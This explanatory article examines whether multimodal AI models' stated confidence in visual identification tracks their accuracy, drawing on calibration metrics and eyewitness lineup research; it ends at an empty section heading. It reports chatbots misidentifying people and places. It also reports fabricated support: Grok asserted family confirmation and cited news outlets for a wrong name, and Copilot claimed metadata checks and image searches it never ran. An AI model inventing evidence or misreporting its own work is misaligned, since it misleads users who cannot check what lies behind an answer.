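# Confidence and accuracy in visual identification by multimodal models

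## Identifying something in an image and saying how sure one is

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on such models. A component called the vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers. A language model then uses those numbers and the user's question to write a reply, one word or piece of a word at a time. People use these systems for visual identification, which means naming the particular thing, kind or individual in an image, or deciding whether two images show the same one. The reply usually indicates how certain the identification is, sometimes with a percentage but more often with wording such as "this is" or "this appears to be". Experiments can test whether this expressed certainty is related to accuracy. Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades in eyewitnesses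 who pick a face out of a police lineup.

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrested a gun from one of them and was hospitalized with gunshot wounds. Pictures of the injured man spread on the social network X, where Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, misidentified him in answers to users. One reply, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong*, began "Yes, the man in the image is Guy Gilboa-Dalal". It added that the man's family had confirmed this, and cited the Times of Israel and CNN. Gilboa-Dalal is an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP story published by The Star, reports the same error and others from the same days, including Grok's description of the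 video of the struggle over the gun as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree.

The reply about Gilboa-Dalal stated the name with certainty, cited two well-known news organisations as support, and gave readers no hint that the name was wrong. *How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After the Bondi Beach Attack* (Boufous, 2025), written for the fact-checking site Misbar, records a different reply that other users got about the same photograph, which said the man "appears to be Keith Siegel", another former hostage. That identification was also wrong, though it was worded less confidently.

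One episode cannot show how common such errors are. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a more systematic test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). It gave seven chatbots ten news photographs by agency photojournalists and asked where, when and by whom each was taken. Of 280 answers, 14 got all three right. OpenAI's then-new GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. Microsoft's Copilot placed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, and supported this by listing metadata checks and image searches that it had not carried out. In other cases, the chatbots hedged correct answers. The task was hard, since finding a photographer's name requires searching archives as well as examining the picture. Companies have since replaced most of the models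 tested.

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking (Full Fact, 2026). It counted 39 major errors in five months, most of them about pictures or video. The count doesn't give an error rate, and Full Fact judged the answers for accuracy, not for how sure they sounded. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website debunked the same claims consistently on a retest. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. OpenAI's objection has some force. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, two of the models identified it as "the back of a bus" and "the East Lancs car boot sale". Answers that far off are easier to understand if the models never received the picture,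 in which case they failed to admit that they couldn't see it more than they failed to recognise it.

### Naming, matching and choosing

In all of these cases, the user supplies a picture and asks the model to name what it shows, such as a species of bird, and the model can answer with anything it has a word for. A wrong name can lead to physical harm. 大皖+ (2026), in *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (roughly, "Certified non-toxic by AI": one man in intensive care after eating wild mushrooms), reported that a man in the Chinese city of Zhuji picked mushrooms near his home, cooked them after an AI identified them as harmless, and suffered acute kidney failure before he recovered. The same article recounts an earlier poisoning that involved the chatbot Doubao. According to an executive at its parent group, Doubao had wrongly named the user's mushroom as an edible species, but had also warned that a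 highly poisonous one looks much like it and strongly advised against eating anything picked in the wild. Any verdict on that reply depends on how much weight the user should have given the warning relative to the name.

Matching means deciding whether two images show the same individual, without needing to name that individual. A border officer does this when comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph, as does a biologist when checking whether two pictures of a whale's tail show the same whale. The answer is either "same" or "different", and either can be wrong. The officer may let an impostor through or stop the passport's rightful owner.

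A model can also misidentify an image by matching it to the wrong scene. In the Tow Center's test, one of OpenAI's models mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one hit by shelling in Ukraine. Columbia Journalism Review traces the mistake to the way chatbots search the web. A reverse image search compares the colours, shapes and textures of pictures, whereas the chatbots mostly described the photograph in words and searched for that description. The error was possible because a description like "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both scenes.

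The remaining task is choosing from a set that may not contain the right answer. Suppose a birdwatcher is trying to match a photograph of a warbler to one of six on a field-guide page. The bird may be a seventh species, in which case the right answer is "none of these". Tests of multimodal models often leave out this possibility. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Instinct vs. Reflection* that most benchmarks for such models are multiple-choice, and in the six they used, the correct answer is always one of the options. A model that can only pick the most likely option is not penalised on such a test, but in ordinary use it will make mistakes when the right answer is not among the options it considers. When the Tow Center showed its chatbots a picture of Pope Leo XIV a few months after his election, most of them recognised the Vatican but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis.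 The researchers suspected that the models had learned from far more pictures of the earlier popes. If so, the models behaved as though Leo were not an option and chose the closest match among the popes who were.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Asking is the one obvious way to find out how sure a human witness is. With a model there are three obvious ways, and they can give different results.

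Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives in its reply. Researchers can ask for a number directly. Dang and colleagues had models report a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, in a fixed format. The figures could add up to more or less than 100%, so a model could rate two options as likely or all of them as doubtful. Users seldom ask for a number, so they get phrases such as "confirmed by", "likely" or "I can't be certain". The model generates these phrases, and figures such as "90%", in the same way as the rest of its reply, without reading them from an internal measure of confidence. Some phrases are general advice rather than assessments of a particular image. In August 2026 a reporter asked several leading Chinese chatbots about mushrooms, according to 大皖+, and all of them cautioned that they could not reliably tell poisonous ones apart. That caution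 is sensible, but if it accompanies every mushroom, it cannot help users judge which identifications are more reliable.

Token probability comes from a step before the text appears. A token is a word or piece of a word, and at each point in its reply the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it must answer with a letter, one can look at the probabilities of the letters. Say a model gives 0.60 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.05 to C, and spreads the other 0.20 over tokens that are not among the options. Dang and colleagues rescale such figures so that the options alone add up to 1:

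p(A) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75

The token confidence of answer A is then 75%. With free naming the calculation is harder, because a model may divide its probability among "robin", "European robin" and "Erithacus rubecula", which are the same answer in different tokens. The confidence calculated for any one name is then lower than the model's total probability for that bird.

One can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question ten times, with some randomness in the replies or small changes in the wording, and counting how often each answer appears. If eight replies say "robin", the confidence in "robin" is 80%. Grok's two names for the man in the Bondi photograph are a crude example, because different users had asked different questions in different threads. Even so, comparing the two replies would have shown that at least one was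 false. However, a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and separate models can make the same mistake. Full Fact found that ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook footage of a London march in September 2025 for a march in May 2026.

Dang and colleagues found that token probability and stated confidence often diverge, so a model may state high confidence in an option to which it gives a low token probability. Which measure is more trustworthy depends on how well each tracks accuracy. Researchers call a measure calibrated when its values match the share of correct answers.

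Most people never compare a chatbot's stated confidence with its token probabilities or with its answers when the question is repeated. The best-known chatbots run on closed models, whose internal parameters are not released, and the chat window shows only the text of the reply. Programmers can sometimes get token probabilities through an API, the interface for sending requests to a model. Dang and colleagues obtained them this way for two of OpenAI's closed models and describe them as easy to get. But a person reading a Grok post on X is not using an API. Anyone can repeat a question, but this takes patience, and a business that handles many images has to pay for each repeat. Most people therefore rely on the stated confidence, usually given in words and in a single reply.

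### The police lineup

A lineup, or identity parade in Britain, tests whether a witness recognises the police's suspect. The police place the suspect, or a photograph or video of the suspect, among several fillers, who are people of similar height, build and complexion known not to have committed the crime. A common American version is a sheet of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers. The officer should tell the witness that the culprit may not be there and that they do not have to choose anyone. Ideally, the officer does not know which face is the suspect's and so cannot give it away with a glance or an encouraging word. The witness then picks one person or nobody, and says how sure they are.

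In a real investigation, nobody at the lineup can be certain whether the suspect is guilty. Researchers avoid this problem by staging the crime. For example, participants might watch a film of a theft. Some then see a target-present lineup, which includes the thief, while others see a target-absent lineup, in which an innocent person replaces the thief. Since the researchers know who the thief is, they can score every response.

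| The witness picks | Target-present lineup | Target-absent lineup |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | Correct identification | False identification of an innocent person |
| A filler | Known error | Known error |
| No one | The culprit goes unrecognised | Correct rejection |

In real cases, the police don't know whether the lineup includes the culprit, so a witness's choice of the suspect may be the best outcome in the table or the worst. If the witness picks a filler, the police know at once that it is a mistake, because it is wrong whether or not the culprit is in the lineup.

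Fillers therefore expose witnesses who are guessing and draw most of the guesses away from the suspect. If 60 witnesses who remember nothing of the culprit's face each pick somebody at random from a six-person target-absent lineup, about 10 will pick the innocent suspect and about 50 will pick fillers. This holds only if the suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a bearded man and only the suspect has a beard, most of the guesses will fall on him. A showup, where the police present one person and ask whether this is the culprit, has no fillers, so every mistaken "yes" falls on the suspect. It is close to the matching task, with the witness's memory in place of one of the photographs.

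Lineup research bears on multimodal models because it has long studied the problem that Grok's readers faced, which is how much to believe an identification and a statement of confidence without being able to inspect what lies behind either. The subject has had sustained attention because the mistakes are serious. In one count of 349 people exonerated by DNA evidence, 258 of the cases involved a mistaken eyewitness. To learn when a witness who claims to be certain is more likely to be right, psychologists have built experiments in which the right answer may be missing and the wrong ones are easy to count. A model differs from a witness in ways that could matter a great deal. It was not at the scene, it has learned from vastly more pictures than any person has seen, and it can answer the same question a thousand times without tiring or remembering its last reply.

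## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

Suppose two models each name the birds in the same 100 photographs, and each gets 60 right. Model A always gives a confidence of 60%. Model B gives 99% for the 60 birds it names correctly and 90% for the 40 it gets wrong. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it doesn't help distinguish the right names from the wrong ones. Model B's confidence is far too high, since every answer it gives at 90% is wrong, but anyone who knows this can pick out every mistake.

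Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how consistently the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact confidence values. Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, while Model B discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

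Which property matters more depends on who is using the figure. Someone who asks a chatbot about one mushroom has no record of its earlier answers and has to take "90%" at face value, so they need calibration. A company that has checked a few thousand past answers can work out how often answers with each figure were right and adjust the figures to match. With Model B, the company would read 99% as 100% and 90% as 0%. Adjustment can't help with Model A, because it gives every answer the same figure. Weather forecasters have long known about this difference. Zhu and Ebert, two forecasting specialists, note that statistical adjustment can always fix a forecast's calibration but cannot improve its ability to separate one situation from another.

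### Scoring a model's confidence

The most common score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, the score doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied ECE to the stated confidence of multimodal models using ten equal bins, a common choice.

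All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence would also have an ECE of 0. With ten equal bins, both of Model B's confidence values fall in the top bin, from 90% to 100%. The average confidence there is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.954 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is about 0.35. Because the bin mixes right and wrong answers, the ECE does not reflect Model B's perfect ranking.

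The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses bins that include their upper edge, so an answer at exactly 90% belongs to the bin that ends at 90%. Model B's answers then fall into two bins, and its ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366. That change is small, but averaging within a bin can hide a more serious problem. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers at 89%, of which 80 are right. In a bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero even though the more confident answers are less accurate.

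The Brier score avoids bins. For each answer, it takes the difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and squares it:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always right and always 100% confident scores 0, and one that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, whether or not its answers are right. Model A scores 0.24. Model B scores 0.324, worse than always reporting 50%, because each wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81.

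Calibration and discrimination both affect the Brier score, and it helps to see them apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out the split that the meteorologist Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (accuracy_k − confidence_k)². This is the penalty for poor calibration, summed over each confidence level k that the model uses. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
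- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (accuracy_k − overall accuracy)². It grows as accuracy at the different confidence levels spreads out from the average, and it lowers the score.
- Uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy). It depends only on how many answers were right, so confidence has no effect on it.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applied this split to five small language models that answered factual and mathematical questions in text. Two of its measures were stated confidence, which the models gave as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and agreement among ten answers to the same question. The last two rows of the table give the paper's results for 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right.

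| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Stated confidence (Ghosh and colleagues) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten answers (Ghosh and colleagues) | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.202 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. Anyone choosing by ECE would have picked it. But agreement among answers had twice the resolution, and that more than made up for its poorer calibration in the Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues explain that stated confidence, once they had recalibrated it, mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. It behaved a good deal like Model A. (The parts in the last two rows don't add up exactly to the totals. As Siegert explains, grouping continuous confidence values into bins leaves a small remainder.)

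For discrimination alone, the usual score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar. To draw the curve, one sets a confidence threshold and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for every threshold. The area under the curve has a simpler reading. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

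AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of 60 right answers with each of 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. Model B ranks every pair correctly and scores 1. Model A ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. The half credit matters when a model keeps giving the same few round confidence figures, because many pairs then tie. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has no term for ties, and taken literally it would give Model A a score of 0.

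AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so stretching or shrinking the scale doesn't change it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that recalibration reduced the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less in the four language models tested. Changing the scale could not have raised the AUROC of that confidence, which was between 0.53 and 0.60, barely above chance.

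AUROC can be unreliable when a model makes very few mistakes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.49 for a small multimodal model's stated confidence and 0.92 for its token probability, on 100 clear photographs of food. The model got 99 of them right, so both AUROCs depend on how its one wrong answer ranks among the 99 right ones.

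A risk-coverage curve shows what discrimination is worth in use. Let the model answer only when its confidence reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers at or above the threshold / all questions

risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold / answers at or above the threshold

The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. With a threshold of 95%, Model B answers 60 of the 100 questions and makes no mistakes. If it also gives 20 of its answers at 90% confidence, it covers 80 questions and its risk rises to 20/80, or 25%. At full coverage its risk is 40%. Model A offers no basis for choosing which questions to leave out, and dropping some at random leaves its risk at about 40% at any coverage. The curve does not include a penalty for unanswered questions, which depends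 on how one scores a refusal.

### How eyewitness researchers measure it

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses first measured the relationship between confidence and accuracy with the point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with accuracy coded as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that the correlation was mostly between 0 and .20 in early studies. These low correlations helped persuade several American courts that a witness's confidence means little.

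In 1996, Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that this conclusion does not follow. The correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, because it depends on how widely witnesses spread themselves over the confidence scale. A short calculation shows why. When confidence is perfectly calibrated, the correlation reduces to a ratio of two standard deviations:

r = standard deviation of confidence / standard deviation of accuracy

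Suppose half the witnesses are 60% sure, half are 80% sure, and each group is right exactly that often. The standard deviation of confidence is 0.10. Overall accuracy is 70%, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46. With perfect calibration, r is the first standard deviation divided by the second, or only about .22. If half the witnesses are instead 10% sure and half are 90% sure, and calibration is still perfect, r is 0.40/0.50 = .80.

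With perfect calibration, r² equals resolution divided by uncertainty, so the low correlation in the first case (r = .22) correctly shows that confidence does little to separate the witnesses who are right from those who are wrong across the whole group. It doesn't show how far to trust one witness who is 80% sure, which is what a juror wants to know. The point-biserial correlation and calibration were also only weakly related in real data, according to a meta-analysis in the doctoral thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices*.

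Wixted and Wells give an example with 30 invented witnesses who each pick someone from a lineup and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is .36. The table groups these witnesses by confidence.

| Confidence | Right, among all picks | Right, among picks of the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
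| 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Accuracy rises steeply in both columns, which few people would guess from a correlation of .36. The numbers are made up and the groups are tiny, so the table isn't evidence about actual witnesses, but it shows that the correlation is a poor guide to how likely a confident pick is to be correct.

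The middle column corresponds to a calibration curve, which plots accuracy at each level of confidence and counts every pick of a filler as a mistake:

calibration at confidence c = correct picks of the suspect / all picks

The right-hand column corresponds to a confidence-accuracy curve, which leaves the fillers out:

suspect accuracy at confidence c = correct picks of the suspect / (correct picks + picks of an innocent suspect)

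The calibration curve shows how well witnesses judge their own memory, and from a witness's point of view picking a filler is as wrong as picking an innocent suspect. Police and courts will not prosecute a filler, so they need to know how often the suspect is guilty when a witness picks the suspect with a given level of confidence. Wixted and Wells recommend the confidence-accuracy curve for this purpose.

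Measuring accuracy over all picks or only over picks of the suspect can give very different results. In one of their examples, which uses eight-person lineups, 80 highly confident witnesses correctly pick the culprit, and another 80 equally confident witnesses pick somebody from a lineup without the culprit. On the calibration curve, these witnesses are right 50% of the time. But if nobody in the lineups stands out, only about one in eight of the mistaken picks, or 10, would land on the innocent suspect. Suspect accuracy is then 80/(80 + 10), or 89%. Many studies estimate false identifications by dividing mistaken picks by lineup size in this way, because they never named one of the innocent people as the suspect. The estimate depends on the assumption that nobody stands out. If the innocent suspect stood out and drew 40 of the 80 mistaken picks, suspect accuracy would be 67%.

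The important features of a confidence-accuracy curve are how steeply it rises and how high it gets. Its height isn't directly comparable with the confidence scale. When half the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who pick at random choose guilty and innocent suspects equally often, so suspect accuracy starts at about 50%. A witness who is 10% sure and right half the time on this measure therefore isn't necessarily underconfident. Because confidence values don't have to match accuracy, the curve works with any ordered scale, including a verbal one, whereas a calibration curve needs percentages.

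When a chatbot names a bird, there are no fillers (options that the user already knows to be wrong), so the user is exposed to every wrong answer. The calibration curve is therefore the closer match for free naming, because it counts every error. The confidence-accuracy curve becomes useful when a test includes fillers.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory offers an explanation of why accuracy should rise with confidence. When an officer compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, the comparison leaves an impression of similarity, which the theory treats as a position on a line. Genuine pairs look more alike on average than mismatched pairs, but some mismatched pairs look more alike than some genuine ones, because an impostor can closely resemble the passport's owner and the owner can look different from an old photograph. The theory therefore represents the impressions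 as two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for genuine pairs further along the line. The officer answers "same" whenever the impression passes a point called the criterion.

As long as the curves overlap, some mistakes are unavoidable. A stricter criterion stops more impostors and also turns away more rightful owners. To separate the officer's ability from the officer's strictness, researchers use two rates. The hit rate H is the share of genuine pairs that the officer accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of mismatched pairs that the officer accepts. From these they calculate:

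d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The result d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means a bias toward "different", and a negative c a bias toward "same".

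An officer who accepts 84% of genuine pairs and 16% of mismatched ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who accepts 50% of genuine pairs and 2.3% of mismatched ones also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. The two distinguish genuine from mismatched pairs equally well, but the colleague is stricter about accepting them. If half the pairs were genuine, the first officer would be right 84% of the time and the colleague 74%, so judging them by accuracy alone would make the first officer seem better at telling the pairs apart.

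For comparison, Wixted and Wells describe an experiment in which the innocent suspect's picture was a photograph of the culprit with details such as hair colour and nose shape changed. Witnesses picked the culprit in 50% of the lineups that included him and the altered version in 26% of the others. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, so the two curves shared about three-quarters of their area.

Confidence enters the theory as distance from the criterion. An impression just past the line produces a hesitant "same", and one far beyond it produces a certain "same". If the two curves have the same width, genuine and mismatched pairs are equally common, and the criterion lies halfway between the centres, the odds that a pair is genuine are

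odds = e^(d′ × x)

where x is the distance past the criterion in standard deviations. With a d′ of 2, a "same" at a distance of 0.1 is right 55% of the time, at a distance of 1 it is right 88% of the time, and at a distance of 2 it is right 98% of the time.

If the photographs are blurrier and d′ falls to 0.5, accuracy still rises with distance from the criterion, but it reaches only 62% at a distance of 1 and 73% at a distance of 2. An officer who still reports 98% confidence at a distance of 2, which was well calibrated for clear photographs, is now badly overconfident. To stay calibrated, the officer has to notice that the task has become harder and report lower confidence at the same distance. At a d′ of 0.5, an impression would have to lie almost 8 standard deviations past the criterion to justify 98% confidence, which practically never happens.

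The measure d′ describes how well someone separates genuine pairs from mismatched ones, while the AUROC of confidence describes how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. An excellent face matcher who was "90% sure" every time would have a high d′ but an AUROC of 0.5. Signal detection theory assumes that confidence comes from the same impression as the answer, which is plausible for a person looking at two faces. But a multimodal model generates its stated confidence as text, and experiments have to establish whether that figure reflects any comparable evidence.

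### The effect of the base rate

Accuracy at a given level of confidence also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit with high confidence in 30% of target-present lineups, and pick the innocent suspect with high confidence in 1% of target-absent ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 lineups.

| Lineups that hold the culprit | Confident picks of the culprit | Confident picks of an innocent suspect | Share of these picks that are right |
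|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 5 | 97% |
| 100 | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| 10 | 3 | about 10 | 23% |

The general formula is Bayes's theorem, with b for the base rate and H and F for the two rates of confident picks:

share right = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

The witnesses have the same memory and the same d′ in every row, and they are 30 times as likely to pick a suspect who is guilty as one who is innocent. A witness who says they are 97% sure is perfectly calibrated when half the lineups include the culprit, but 20 points overconfident when a tenth do. A calibration result therefore applies to a witness or model on a particular mix of cases, and it may not hold for another mix.

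A low base rate also makes confidence more informative. Wixted and Wells calculated the effect from an experiment with fair lineups. With a base rate of 80%, picks of the suspect would be right 98.5% of the time at high confidence and 94.0% at low confidence, so a court would lose little by ignoring confidence. With a base rate of 30%, the figures would be 87.7% and 62.8%.

In laboratory studies, researchers set the base rate, usually at 50%. In police work nobody knows it, and it depends on how much evidence detectives want before they put someone in a lineup. In a study of 306 Northern California lineups in which a witness had picked someone, the police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases. For Houston, researchers estimated a base rate of 35% by fitting a signal detection model to how often witnesses picked suspects and fillers at each level of confidence. Wixted and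 Wells, who both worked on the Houston study, stress that this estimate could be wrong because it depends on the model and on the assumption that all the lineups were fair, which the researchers had checked for only 30 of them.

Anyone testing a multimodal model can choose the base rate, and can therefore measure both H and F. A user can then use those rates to calculate how accurate a confident identification is at the base rate in their own setting. The multiple-choice benchmarks that Dang and colleagues used have no target-absent trials, so they can't be used to measure F. A model with excellent calibration on them may still be overconfident when the right answer is missing.

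## When a confident eyewitness is right, and when not

The low correlations found in the early experiments shaped what American courts told jurors about confidence. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" between certainty and accuracy, and told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to consider how certain a witness was. New Jersey later adopted jury instructions that call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

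Those correlations mixed witnesses who picked somebody from the lineup with witnesses who picked nobody. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler separated the two groups in a meta-analysis of 30 experiments. The correlation was about .41 among choosers, who picked either the suspect or a filler, and noticeably weaker among non-choosers. Courts mostly hear from choosers, since a witness who picked nobody cannot point to the defendant. Yet Wixted and Wells complain that later authors often cited the meta-analysis as proof that confidence means little.

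A 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells shows the same difference in percentages. Participants watched a film showing a thief and a waiter, then tried to pick each man from a lineup. Choosers who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter. Among non-choosers, accuracy rose much less with confidence. A likely reason is that a chooser can judge how well one face matches their memory, while a non-chooser has to judge whether six poor matches mean that the culprit is absent or that the memory has faded.

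### The same data, analysed again

In 2017 Wixted and Wells reanalysed the published experiments with the confidence-accuracy curve, which leaves out picks of fillers. They found 20 studies of adults in which the researchers had tried to make the lineups fair and had asked about confidence within five minutes of the choice. Fifteen of these used a scale from 0 to 100, so their results could be averaged. When witnesses picked a suspect with 0–20% confidence, the suspect was the culprit 63.7% of the time, compared with 97.1% at 90–100% confidence. Across the studies, the figure ranged from 37.5% to 83.3% at low confidence and from 94.2% to 99.7% at high confidence.

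Raw data survived for three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis, and they gave the same result. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy among choosers in these three was .37, close to the .41 for the full set. Suspect accuracy averaged 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest.

The figure of 97.1% depends heavily on the fillers, because for most of the studies Wixted and Wells had to estimate false identifications by dividing mistaken picks by lineup size. For a six-person lineup, one can work backwards from their result. A suspect accuracy of 97.1% means about 5.6 correct picks of the culprit for every mistaken pick from a lineup without the culprit:

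- If one-sixth of those mistakes fall on the innocent suspect, suspect accuracy is 5.6 / (5.6 + 1/6), or 97%.
- If half of them do, because the suspect stands out, it is 5.6 / (5.6 + 1/2), or 92%.
- If every one of them counts as an error, accuracy is 5.6 / (5.6 + 1), or 85%.

The last figure is the best comparison for a chatbot's free naming. Even 85% is far better than courts expected from the early correlations.

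### The five pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to lineups that meet five conditions, which they call "pristine". A group of eyewitness researchers had recommended all five in 1998.

A lineup should contain only one suspect, and everyone else in it should be a known innocent. If all six people are suspects, a witness who guesses will always pick a suspect, and no choice will reveal that the witness was wrong. Police in North Carolina made this mistake in 1984, when they showed Jennifer Thompson photographs of several suspects in her rape. She picked Ronald Cotton, who was innocent, and he spent more than ten years in prison.

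The suspect should not stand out in the lineup, as two experiments comparing fair and unfair lineups show. Wetmore and colleagues (2015) found that identifications of the suspect made with the highest confidence were 100% accurate in fair lineups and 80% accurate in lineups biased against the innocent suspect. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed participants a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, highly confident identifications of the suspect were right about 66% of the time. When everyone had it, or it was covered up on every face, they were right about 86% of the time. The 86% figure is still well below the usual 95% or more for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

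An unfair lineup steers guesses towards the suspect and can also make witnesses more confident in their choice. Witnesses partly judge a face by how much better it matches their memory than the faces beside it, so poor fillers can make a mediocre match feel like a strong one. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) found that adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they wrongly picked someone who did resemble him. Police can check a lineup by giving the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and asking them to find the suspect. If these people pick the suspect more often than they would by chance, the lineup is unfair.

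The officer should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. Witnesses tend to treat a lineup as a search for the culprit and feel they have failed if they choose nobody. But when Quinlivan and colleagues (2012) led witnesses to believe beforehand that the culprit would be in the lineup, the warning lost most of its effect. The witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them.

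The officer who runs the lineup should not know which person is the suspect. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) assigned some participants to run lineups as administrators and others to be witnesses. The culprit was never in the lineup, but the researchers led some administrators to believe that he was in a particular position. When witnesses picked the person in that position, they were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. All the administrators followed a script and said they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

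Lineup records are also more complete when the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry (2014), administrators who knew the suspect's identity often failed to record picks of fillers, while those who did not know it recorded every pick. Such picks are useful evidence because witnesses make them more often when the suspect is innocent. In a national survey, 37% of American police agencies said they do not write a report when a witness fails to pick the suspect.

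Finally, the officer should ask the witness about their confidence immediately after they choose, before anyone can comment on the choice. No later statement of confidence has been shown to track accuracy as closely as the 2017 analysis found for this first one.

The evidence for the five conditions is uneven. Experiments have shown directly that unfair lineups make highly confident identifications less accurate. There are good reasons to expect that violating the other conditions also does harm, and some evidence that it inflates confidence, but Wixted and Wells acknowledge that nobody had studied in detail how much it would reduce accuracy at high confidence. They express no such reservation about low confidence. If a witness hesitates at the first identification, the risk of error is high enough that a court should be wary, however well or badly police ran the lineup.

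### Real witnesses in Houston

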